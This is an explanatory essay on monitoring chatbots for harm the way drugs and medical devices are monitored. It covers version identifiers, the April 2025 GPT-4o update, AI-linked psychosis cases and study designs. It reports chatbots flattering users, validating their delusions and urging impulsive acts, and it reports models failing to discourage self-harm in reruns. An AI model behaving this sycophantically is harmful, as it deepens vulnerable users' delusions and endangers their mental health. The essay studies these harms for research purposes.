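In 2013 the FDA told manufacturers to put a standard code, the unique device identifier (UDI), on medical devices so that a patient's record could show exactly which product was used, but ten years later few records contained it. AI systems are harder to identify than implants because a provider can change a system overnight without changing its name, and because nobody prescribes or bills for it.

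### The two parts of the code

The US Code of Federal Regulations divides a unique device identifier (UDI) into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part, the device identifier, gives the company and the specific version or model. The variable part, the production identifier, gives the lot or batch, serial number, expiry date and date of manufacture, if the label includes them. Two infusion pumps of the same model share a device identifier but have different serial numbers. If one batch had faulty valves, a hospital that had recorded only device identifiers would know that it owned the model, but not whether any of its pumps came from that batch.

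Nearly every device must have the code on its label and package, according to guidance from the FDA. Downloaded software has neither, so another part of the Code of Federal Regulations sets special rules for software that is a medical device in its own right. The version number goes into the production identifier, and users must be able to see the whole code in plain text, either at start-up or through a menu command such as "About". In a common format, an invented example would look like this:

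(01)09506000134352(10)5.2

The digits after (01) are the device identifier, and 5.2 is the version number. A routine update to version 5.3 changes only the version number. These identification rules, like the other device rules, don't cover a general-purpose chatbot.

### From the label to the patient's record

Someone still has to copy the code into the record, usually by scanning a barcode. The *Barcode at the Point of Care Work Group Report* (2019), from AHRMM, an association of hospital supply managers, found that 52% of health care providers did not scan manufacturers' UDIs at the point of care. Some packages have several barcodes, each with different information, and 22% of respondents said the right one was hard to pick out.

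*Endovascular Aneurysm Repair Devices as a Use Case for Postmarketing Surveillance* (Wang, Panickan and colleagues, 2023) studied 13,941 patients in the US Veterans Affairs health system who had received a graft to repair a bulge in the aorta, the main artery. Nineteen of them had part of a unique device identifier (UDI) on file, and none had a complete one. Some of the operations took place before the 2013 rule requiring UDIs on device labels, but the study period ran to the end of 2021. The team had to write software that read the clinical notes to find out which graft each patient had.

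Record-keeping rules have not ensured that researchers can identify the device a patient received. American health record systems must be able to store unique device identifiers (UDIs) to get official certification, but hospitals don't have to use the feature, according to *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*. South Korean hospitals must document the UDIs of implants, but *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* reports that the codes don't routinely reach the database that researchers use. The researchers could see that a patient had a dialysis catheter but not which product it was.

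The code could also be recorded on insurance claims. In June 2023, a federal advisory panel declined to recommend adding it, The Hospitalist reports. Cook Group, a large device maker, had supported the idea, while the manufacturers' trade association wanted UDIs only in health records. The claims format under discussion has room only for the device identifier, according to FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System*. Such a claim could show which program a hospital had used, but not which version.

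Hospitals will soon have more reason to record UDIs. *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, summarises a rule that adds a measure on implant UDIs, starting in 2027. As proposed in April, hospitals would report with a single yes or no whether they had captured the complete code for every implant. A "no" could mean that a hospital had missed the code for one implant or for all of them. The measure does not cover software.

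### Two records of the same hip

Software that reads notes can fill part of the gap, but its accuracy figures can be misleading. In *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records*, Callahan and colleagues measured 96% precision for implant names against the operative reports themselves. They also compared their results with a Stanford joint replacement registry covering 1,877 of the same patients. For the eight most common components, the two sources agreed in 72% of cases and conflicted in 17%, and information was missing in the other 11%.

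A conflict doesn't show which source was wrong. The registry may contain mistakes, and a patient with two artificial hips may have two different implants. Mistakes in either source would make real differences between products look smaller. Excluding missing cases, the sources conflicted 19% of the time. Suppose the software was wrong in every conflict, and that two equally common implants had true revision rates of 10% and 20%. If 19% of the patients in each group really had the other implant, the rates would appear to be 11.9% and 18.1%, and the twofold difference would shrink to 1.5-fold.

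### When the product changes and the name does not

A hip implant stays the same after a surgeon identifies it. Biological medicines are more like AI systems because they can change while keeping the same name. Living cells produce them, and a small change in how a company makes or formulates one can alter how patients' bodies react to it.

The best-known case is Eprex, a brand of epoetin, which prompts the body to make red blood cells. In 1998 the manufacturer replaced human albumin, a stabilising ingredient, in the version sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, doctors reported more cases of pure red cell aplasia, in which patients almost stop making red blood cells. The patients' immune systems were attacking both the drug and the natural hormone it imitates. One leading explanation is that the new stabiliser drew substances out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes.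 Cases fell after the manufacturer changed the stoppers and kidney doctors began injecting the drug into a vein instead of under the skin.

Investigators could connect the rise to the new formula because they knew when it had gone on sale. They would have needed batch numbers to trace a fault in a single batch, and only a minority of reports on biological medicines include them.

The AFX, one of the aortic grafts in Wang's study, is a similar case with published figures. Its fabric covering was not durable enough, and the manufacturer changed the fabric in all grafts made after July 1, 2014. Goodney, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Use of linked registry claims data for long term surveillance of devices*, used a registry linked to Medicare claims to compare early and late AFX grafts with three other makes. The pooled figure in the table is an average weighted by the number of patients.

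| Graft | Patients | Needed another procedure within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Early AFX | 942 | 17.4% |
| Late AFX | 1,350 | 11.5% |
| All AFX, pooled | 2,292 | about 13.9% |
| Other makes | 18,197 | 11.4% |

The early AFX grafts had a rate 53% higher than that of other makes. An investigator who treated AFX as one product would have seen an excess of about 22% and blamed the newer grafts for a fault they didn't appear to share.

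Goodney and colleagues sorted the grafts by the date of the operation, using January 1, 2015 as the cutoff. Hospitals keep grafts in stock, so some patients classed as "late" may have received the old version. Some patients treated near the end of 2014 may also have received the new one. These errors make the two versions look more alike than they were. A production identifier with the date of manufacture would have avoided them.

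The same data showed the excess risk as early as mid-2013, before the first US warnings in 2017. At that point every AFX graft still had the old fabric, so there were no better grafts to lower the measured risk.

Knowing which version of a device each patient received doesn't settle whether the newest version is safe. Wang and colleagues found that 11.6% of patients with the most recent model, AFX2, had a certain kind of serious leak within five years, compared with 5.7% of patients with other makes. Goodney and colleagues measured a different outcome, repeat procedures, over three years, so their finding and Wang's could both be right.

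### What would identify a chatbot

A single product name can cover several AI models (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *IDs for AI Systems*). A system's capabilities also depend on its context, instructions and connected tools, according to Ziosi and colleagues. To know what a patient had used, an investigator would therefore need to identify at least the model, context, instructions and tools involved.

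| What to record | Why it matters | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and plan | Free and paying users may get different models | The user |
| Model version | The provider can retrain a model and keep its name | The provider |
| Hidden instructions | Text added to every conversation affects tone and limits | The provider or app maker |
| Routing | The product may send some messages to a different model | The provider |
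| Memory | Details stored from earlier conversations affect later answers | The provider, and partly the user |
| Tools | A harmful answer may come from a web page that the system read | The provider or app maker |
| Company in between | An app maker may have changed the instructions or retrained the model | The app maker |

The woman with delusions about her neighbours could probably fill in only the first row. If she used a companion app, she might not know whose model it ran on. The app maker may not know either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the possibility that a company running a model for others lies about which model it is.

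### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made ChatGPT excessively flattering and led it to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts the sequence of events, using the single name GPT-4o throughout.

| Date | What users got |
|---|---|
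| Before April 24 | The previous version, except for a small test group |
| April 24–25 | The new version, in stages |
| Late on April 27 | The new version with different hidden instructions |
| From April 28, for about 24 hours | A mixture, as OpenAI restored the previous version |
| After that | The previous version |

Suppose a patient came to a clinic on May 12 and the doctor wrote that she had been using ChatGPT for several weeks. She had probably talked to the version from before the April update, the updated version, the updated version with altered instructions, and then the earlier version again. Writing "GPT-4o" in the note wouldn't distinguish them, because OpenAI had made five major updates under that name in the year since its release. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

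Clinical notes could not have revealed the problem with this update in time, even if every note had included the version. Vanderbilt's clinicians documented 24 cases of chatbot-related psychosis in the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, an average of about 0.14 cases every four days, so doubling the risk for four days would have added only about 0.14 cases. OpenAI, which had users' feedback and its own data, concluded within three days that something was wrong.

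### Guessing the version from the date

Those 24 cases are 86% of the 28 found by Bergson and colleagues, who had no version numbers and used the date of the note instead. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, concluded that most patients had presented after the release of "the more sycophantic GPT-4o". The published paper is more cautious. It says that the large number of cases after the release coincides with reports of sycophancy in the model, but that the study can't establish cause.

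The dates don't support a stronger conclusion. About 57% of the study period came after GPT-4o's release, so if cases had been spread evenly, 16 of the 28 would have fallen after it anyway. Growth in chatbot use and greater awareness among doctors could easily account for the eight cases beyond those 16. The 13 patients whose notes did not name ChatGPT may have used another company's product.

GPT-4o also stopped being the default for paying users well before the Vanderbilt study ended. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, tested ChatGPT on two days in late August 2025 and found three versions: GPT-5, by then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous default; and a free version that needed no account. The Vanderbilt study continued for another seven months, and a patient who became ill in that period could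 have been using any of the three.

Shen and colleagues gave each version 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary ones, and clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. All three versions often responded badly to the psychotic prompts, but GPT-5 did better than the free version. According to JAMA Network's news release, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. They may therefore be more likely to use the free version, so comparing harm between versions would partly mean comparing poorer patients with richer ones.

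Using dates worked fairly well for the aortic grafts because a surgeon implants a graft once, on a known day. But people may use a chatbot for months, through several updates, and the date on a clinical note is only the day a clinician wrote about that use.

### What mixing versions costs

Suppose equal numbers of people use five versions of a chatbot at the same time, and one version doubles the risk of some harm. If investigators can't tell the versions apart, they see only the average:

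(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2

As a rough rule, detecting a 20% rise takes 25 times as many events as detecting a doubling. Pooling all five versions supplies events five times as fast, so detecting the 20% rise in the pooled data takes about five times as long as detecting a doubling in a single version.

The score used to monitor vaccines gives a slightly smaller penalty. If investigators expect μ events and the risk is R times the normal level, the log-likelihood ratio will typically be about

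μ(R ln R − R + 1)

The table shows roughly when the score would reach an alarm threshold of 4, assuming the chatbot's users would have 40 events a month if every version were harmless.

| Versions in equal use | Rise in the pooled rate | Time to alarm if the version is known | Time to alarm if versions are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 5 | 20% | 1.3 months | 5.3 months |
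| 10 | 10% | 2.6 months | 21 months |

With five versions, pooling makes detection take about four times as long. OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in a year, or about once every ten weeks. If versions last that long, investigators who know which version each person used would get an alarm while people were still using the harmful one. With pooled data, the provider would probably replace that version, and the rate would return to normal, before the alarm. A pooled rise of 10% or 20% is also small enough that an error in the expected count could explain it, and waiting longer wouldn't rule that out.

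Splitting the data too finely is also a problem. If every change to the hidden instructions counts as a new version, most versions will have too few events to analyse, and the number of tests will multiply. The best approach is probably to record as much detail as possible and combine similar versions during the analysis, because investigators can't separate versions later if nobody recorded which was which.

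### Nobody counts the users

Wang and colleagues had almost no UDIs, but they knew who had received a graft because hospitals record every operation. Insurance claims can also be used to count recipients, even when they identify products poorly. Each South Korean claim code covers an average of 53 UDIs, according to figures cited in *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system*, so it shows roughly what kind of device a patient received, but not which one.

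Chatbots leave no such record outside the company. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure isn't a usable denominator for the update because it doesn't show how many of those people used the new version during the few days it was available, how many lived near a particular hospital, or how many already had a psychotic illness. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since some people have two and some families share one.

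The total also doesn't measure dose, so someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for five hours every night. A drug record normally includes the amount and the dates. Without similar details for chatbots, investigators can't check whether heavier users come to more harm.

The Vanderbilt figures don't include the number of chatbot users, which is needed to calculate the risk per user. If 10% of the 215,712 patients used chatbots, the 28 recorded cases amount to 1.3 per 1,000 users. If 60% did, the rate is 0.2 per 1,000. The risk per user could therefore differ sixfold, even before allowing for cases that nobody recorded.

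Providers could supply much of the missing information without revealing any conversations. For each version, a provider could publish the dates it was in use and the number of people who used it each day, broken down by country, age group and hours of use. Like sales data for a drug, these figures would give regional studies a denominator, but they wouldn't show whether a particular patient was among the users.

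### Version stamps

The "About" menu required for medical software would be an easy first step for chatbots, but it shows only the current version. Investigators need to know which version produced a past conversation, so each conversation should permanently record its version identifier. Providers would also need to issue a new identifier whenever they changed the chatbot's hidden instructions. Otherwise, ChatGPT would have had the same identifier on April 26 and April 28, even though its instructions changed between those dates.

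App makers would need to pass on the underlying model's identifier along with their own, and someone would still have to copy it into the medical record. If half of providers don't scan a barcode on a package in front of them, few will ask for a version number on a patient's phone unless the record system has a field for it.

### An identifier for every conversation

Chan and colleagues propose a more precise identifier, which would refer to a single "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. Even asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer would create a new instance. Each identifier would carry or link to other information, such as the instance's hidden instructions, stored memory, test results, past incidents and any other instances it had started. Incidents could be grouped by instance, by user, by version or across all versions of a system.

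The proposal also deals with fraud. An attacker might alter an identifier in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different system. Encryption, digital signatures and methods that tie an identifier to a particular output would help against these attacks. But a signature proves only who issued the identifier, so it will still be valid if the issuing company misstates which model it runs.

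Chan and colleagues were thinking mainly of people and software that need the identifier while they are dealing with an AI system, such as a business deciding whether to let it make a payment. A psychiatrist would need the identifier months later, and might have to get it from a patient who had deleted the conversation. They leave open how long identifiers should remain available, and leave chains of companies for later work. They recommend only limited trials for now, and think services should still accept AI systems that have no identifier. Models that people run on their own computers might never have one.

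An identifier linking a medical record to the patient's conversation with an AI system could also compromise privacy, by revealing far more than the patient had told the doctor. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different details to different parties, with the user's identity perhaps available only to government authorities. For most surveillance, it would be enough for the medical record to include the system's version, without a link to the conversation.

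### Plans for changes to medical software

When the FDA approves a medical device that uses AI, it can also approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they might introduce. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The plan could give investigators a list of expected changes to look for, but it doesn't add the version to any patient's record.

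A similar plan for chatbots would probably not have stopped the April update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did its trial with a small number of users. A plan that required the update to pass OpenAI's pre-release tests would have let it through, because none of them was designed to measure sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

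### Asking the patient

Au Yeung and colleagues, Bergson and colleagues, and a commenter quoted in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* all want clinicians to routinely ask psychiatric patients about AI use. The answers would supply the missing local count of users. To help identify the version, clinicians would also need to ask whether the patient pays for the product and over what dates they used it.

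Patients can't be expected to remember a chatbot's version number, and some will leave out other details too. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that in some reported cases, patients disclosed that they had used a chatbot but not what they had told it. Their answers would still help to establish exposure but would be less useful for working out what the chatbot did.

Routine questions would be most useful alongside a public calendar of versions. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. If providers also published the dates when each version reached free and paying users, an investigator could use the product, plan and dates of use to narrow down which version most patients had used. The calendar would not cover routing or memory, which vary between conversations and which only the provider can look up.

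## Judging whether the AI caused the harm

A patient's record could show exactly which version of a chatbot she used and for how long, but not whether the chatbot made her ill. Drug regulators have the same difficulty, because people who take a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. Their assessors consider whether the illness followed the drug, whether something else could explain it, and whether the drug could plausibly cause that kind of illness. They also check whether it improved when the patient stopped the drug, came back when the patient restarted it, and changed in severity with the dose.

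### How assessors judge a single case

In the WHO-UMC system, an assessor weighs all this and picks one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (more information is on its way) or unassessable. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden developed the system with the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme. According to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), the guidelines are deliberately loose, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgment.

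The Naranjo score uses fixed points instead. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the results, with 0 for "don't know".

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it come back when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
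| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it come back when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

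A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

Few cases reach 9, because doctors rarely give a placebo and often have no drug level, change of dose or earlier reaction to go on. Without those four answers, a case can score 9 only with full marks on the other six questions. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011), seven assessors scored 40 suspected reactions, and only 8 of the 280 ratings were "definite". Some cases, such as repeated fevers with low white blood cells during chemotherapy, fell short even though every assessor thought the drug was clearly to blame.

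The seven assessors' agreement score was 0.45. Gallagher and colleagues then turned the questions into a flowchart and reached 0.60 with it on 40 new cases. But when Mouton and colleagues tried the flowchart on 48 cases from South African hospitals, agreement was only 0.27. Agreement was higher with the looser WHO-UMC system, at 0.61, and two assessors chose the same category in 34 of the 48 cases. All four assessors came from one university department, so assessors elsewhere may agree less. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compares ten algorithms on 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital and reports that the verdict also varies with the method. Even assessors who agree can be wrong, because they may share a mistaken belief about a drug.

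### The San Francisco case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. She started using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Among other things, she wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him.

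ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, said "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him. She recovered, relapsed three months later, and recovered again.

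| | First episode | Recovery | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intensive use of GPT-4o | Use apparently stopped | Extensive use, by then of GPT-5 |
| Stimulant (methylphenidate) | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant (venlafaxine) | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |
| Sleep | Very little | Sedative available | Little, because of air travel |

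**Timing.** The chat logs help most here because they record the order of her questions and the chatbot's replies. The conversations came before the hospital admission, and she became more convinced as they went on. But she was already asking about a digital brother she was "supposed to find", so the idea may have come before anything the chatbot told her. The logs don't record what she believed before she typed, and she had lost sleep before she first opened the chatbot.

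Pierre and colleagues list other possible explanations: her mood disorder, the stimulant, lack of sleep and a self-described tendency to magical thinking. The logs can't rule out any of these. In Live Science's article *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, said the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

**Improvement on stopping.** The patient improved while she was not using ChatGPT, but her doctors had also paused the stimulant and given her an antipsychotic, so we can't tell from this case which of these changes helped.

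**Return on restarting.** The relapse has the same problem, because everything listed in the table's five rows changed back. The chatbot had also changed to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept this as evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. It is weaker evidence about the first episode, because a delusion formed with GPT-4o's help could return without that help.

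Investigators can estimate dose from the logs by counting messages and hours of use. But her chatbot use and her illness built up together over a very short time, so a count would not show whether the use worsened the illness or the illness increased the use.

**Plausibility.** The logs help here too, because they contain what the chatbot wrote. Pierre and colleagues conclude from them that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" and was not just the subject of her delusion, as a television might be. Two papers give the mechanism some support. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and its default replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue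 that a flattering chatbot can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. Neither paper shows that chatbots cause psychosis.

Taken literally, the Naranjo questions give ChatGPT 5 points: two for timing, one for the recovery, two for the relapse and one for objective evidence of the psychosis, minus one for other possible causes. Methylphenidate gets 6 because stimulants are a well-documented cause of psychosis. Both would count as "probable". An assessor who gave no credit for the recovery or the relapse, because so much else changed, would score them 2 and 3, making both "possible". That seems fairer, but the score can't show whether ChatGPT or methylphenidate mattered more, or whether the psychosis required both.

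### Causes that work together

One cause of a harm may lead to another, but the question about other causes implies that they are alternatives. Ms A's sleepless shift at work was independent of the chatbot, but she spent her next sleepless night using ChatGPT, so that loss of sleep was not a separate cause.

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work with AI. He used cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. He was also sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI. If the work kept him awake and the lack of sleep made him worse, AI contributed to the harm even if no chatbot endorsed a delusion. An assessor using the Naranjo score would still deduct a point for the lost sleep as an alternative cause.

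Assessors also have this trouble with drugs. Mouton and colleagues' raters complained that the flowchart gave no instructions for reactions to drug combinations. Harms involving chatbots probably have several causes in most cases, which is a good reason to avoid labels that name only one. *Digital Adverse Events* criticises the term "AI-induced psychosis" for implying more about cause than the evidence supports.

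### Why users and non-users differ

Even for drugs, assessors at UMC typically need several reports to judge whether the product caused the harm, according to UMC's *Clinical assessment*. They evaluate the reports using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes the strength of an association and its consistency across studies. Measuring strength requires comparing groups, and a difference between heavy chatbot users and other people may arise because the heavy users were worse off to begin with.

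An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100,000 people, 10,000 are distressed and have a 5% chance of a psychiatric crisis within a year, while the rest have a 0.5% chance. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 60% of the distressed people use it heavily, compared with 30% of the others.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed people | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Other people | 27,000 | 63,000 |
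| Crises | 435 | 515 |
| Crises per 1,000 people | 13.2 | 7.7 |

Heavy users have 1.7 times as many crises per person, only because distressed people are more likely to use the chatbot. Comparing distressed users with distressed non-users would remove the difference, but would require a record of who was distressed.

The illness may also increase use before anyone recognises it. Someone becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so a burst of messages at 3 a.m. may be an early symptom. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* treats the many first episodes among the Vanderbilt cases as a sign of special vulnerability. If early psychosis leads people to chatbots, that could also explain them. Drug researchers sometimes deal with this problem by ignoring any use in the few weeks before a diagnosis. In Ms A's case, that would probably discard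 all her chatbot use before her first admission.

Following people over time only partly helps establish whether the AI caused the harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being among users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The study surveyed 1,182 users, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. The statistical correction for the missing people depends on assumptions about why they left. A divorce or a lost job during the year could also have both increased someone's chatbot use and lowered their well-being.

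Uneven questioning can produce an even larger error. Suppose 40% of patients use chatbots, whether or not they are psychotic, but doctors who have read about AI psychosis ask half of the psychotic patients about chatbot use and only a tenth of the others. The notes will then record use in 20% of psychotic patients and 4% of the rest, and the odds of recorded use will be six times as high in the psychotic group. Better statistics alone therefore can't easily overcome the Danish researchers' caveat that nobody knows how their patients would have fared without a chatbot.

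A control outcome, meaning one that AI could not have affected, can reveal some of these problems if it is open to the same bias as the harm under study. In the invented example, appendicitis would not work because distress doesn't cause it. Crises in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would work much better. If people who later became heavy users already had 1.7 times as many crises in 2021, the chatbot can't have caused that difference. No published study of chatbot harm seems to have made this check.

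### Comparing people with themselves

In a self-controlled case series, investigators study only people who had the harmful event and compare how often it occurred during periods of use and periods of non-use. This avoids comparing users with non-users. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how researchers first applied the method to vaccines.

Suppose a person's weekly risk is λ without the chatbot and ρλ with it, and that the person spends e weeks using it and u weeks not using it. If one event occurred, the probability that it fell in a week of use is

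ρλe / (ρλe + λu) = ρe / (ρe + u)

The personal risk λ cancels, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as genes or childhood trauma. If 40 people each used a chatbot for 13 weeks of a year, and 20 of their 40 crises fell in those weeks, the estimate of ρ is (20/13) / (20/39) = 3.

The method doesn't cancel out things that change during the year, and lost sleep, a bereavement or a stopped prescription could all coincide with heavier use. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a British study of shingles, sets out the method's assumptions, one of which is that the event does not change later exposure. Chatbot use will often violate this assumption. After her second admission, for example, Ms A planned to use ChatGPT only for professional purposes. If everyone used a harmless chatbot until they had a crisis and then gave it up, every crisis would fall in a period of use,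 and the chatbot would look extremely dangerous.

Another assumption is that the event doesn't end the period of observation, so the standard method is unsuitable for suicide.

Vaccine researchers can partly correct for events that change later exposure. A child who has just had a convulsion may get a vaccine late, which makes convulsions look unusually rare just before vaccination. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* examines treating the time just before vaccination as a separate period. Investigators could do the same with the weeks before a person began using a chatbot heavily. An unusually high number of crises in those weeks would suggest that illness was leading to use. This method would not detect early symptoms that nobody recorded, and it wouldn't help with people who give up the chatbot after a crisis.

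The method also needs dated periods of use and non-use, which notes rarely contain. No one seems to have published a study of this kind on chatbots and psychiatric harm.

### What randomised trials have found

Random assignment deals with both distress and early illness because, on average, it spreads them evenly between the groups. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers also checked for messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

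The 14-day group became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Mood and general well-being did not differ detectably between the groups. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break.

The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported what they expected to feel. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the control group, but among those who shared their data, actual ChatGPT use did not differ significantly. The break may have led to lasting social habits, or the people who stayed in the trial may have differed from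 those who left. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people most attached to it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned people to use AI rather than give it up. They altered a language model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

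People who had a warmer version became more attached to it, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who had a colder one. Kirk and colleagues also assigned conversation topics at random. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that emotional topics brought no benefit and political ones brought a small one, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the month-long study and the single-conversation study.

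In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to Replika, a companion app, or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants.

None of these trials could detect a rare psychiatric harm. If a chatbot caused psychosis in one user in 10,000 a year, month-long trials of 2,028 people would see, on average, about one case in every 60 trials. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that deliberately giving people a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical.

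A trial of stopping chatbot use would be easier to justify. Investigators could randomly assign patients recovering from psychosis to usual care, either alone or with help to stay off chatbots. Relapse is common enough to study this way. If 30% of patients would otherwise relapse within a year and the help reduced this to 20%, a trial with about 290 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The result would not apply to people who have never had psychosis.

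### Rerunning the conversation

Someone with Ms A's chat log could send GPT-4o the same messages again, whereas a doctor can't give her the same pill on the same night again to see if the result changes. Because a chatbot's replies vary, a single rerun reveals little. If 80 of 100 reruns encouraged her belief, the harmful reply was typical of the system, and if only two did, it was a rare failure.

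In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, collected one reply, and had another model check it for delusional content and other harmful behaviour. For the next message they went back to the original transcript, so a model's new replies never affected the rest of the conversation.

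| Source of the replies | Delusional replies |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4, a later model | 15.6% |

The score dropped to 50.3% even though GPT-4o had also written at least 64% of the original replies. One reason may be that Moore and colleagues selected conversations because they contained harmful replies. A model that gives such replies half the time will score far above 50% on conversations chosen this way, and closer to 50% when someone reruns them. The original product may also have used hidden instructions, stored memories or a different version of GPT-4o. A low score on a rerun therefore doesn't rule out the system the patient used as a cause of the harm.

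Conversation length also matters. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Accurately rerunning a conversation therefore requires its whole history and the exact model version, which is often unknown. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which first described these transcripts, the researchers could not determine which model nine of the 19 users had talked to.

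Even a perfect rerun reproduces only the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from an invented user who gradually becomes psychotic. He gets worse whatever the model replies, so a model that might have persuaded a real person to get some sleep on day 3 receives the same day 4 message as a model that agreed with him. If a rerun of Ms A's conversation produced a firm refusal, it would not show whether she would have gone to bed, rephrased the question or opened another chatbot.

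In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play a chatbot in 300 short conversations. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But a real paranoid person may react differently from a language model imitating one.

### What counts as a dose?

A tablet contains a known number of milligrams whatever the patient's mood, but chatbot use has no equivalent unit of dose. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while the time they usually spent on AI each day made no detectable difference. An investigator would therefore have found a relationship between dose and loneliness only by measuring dose in years rather than minutes per day.

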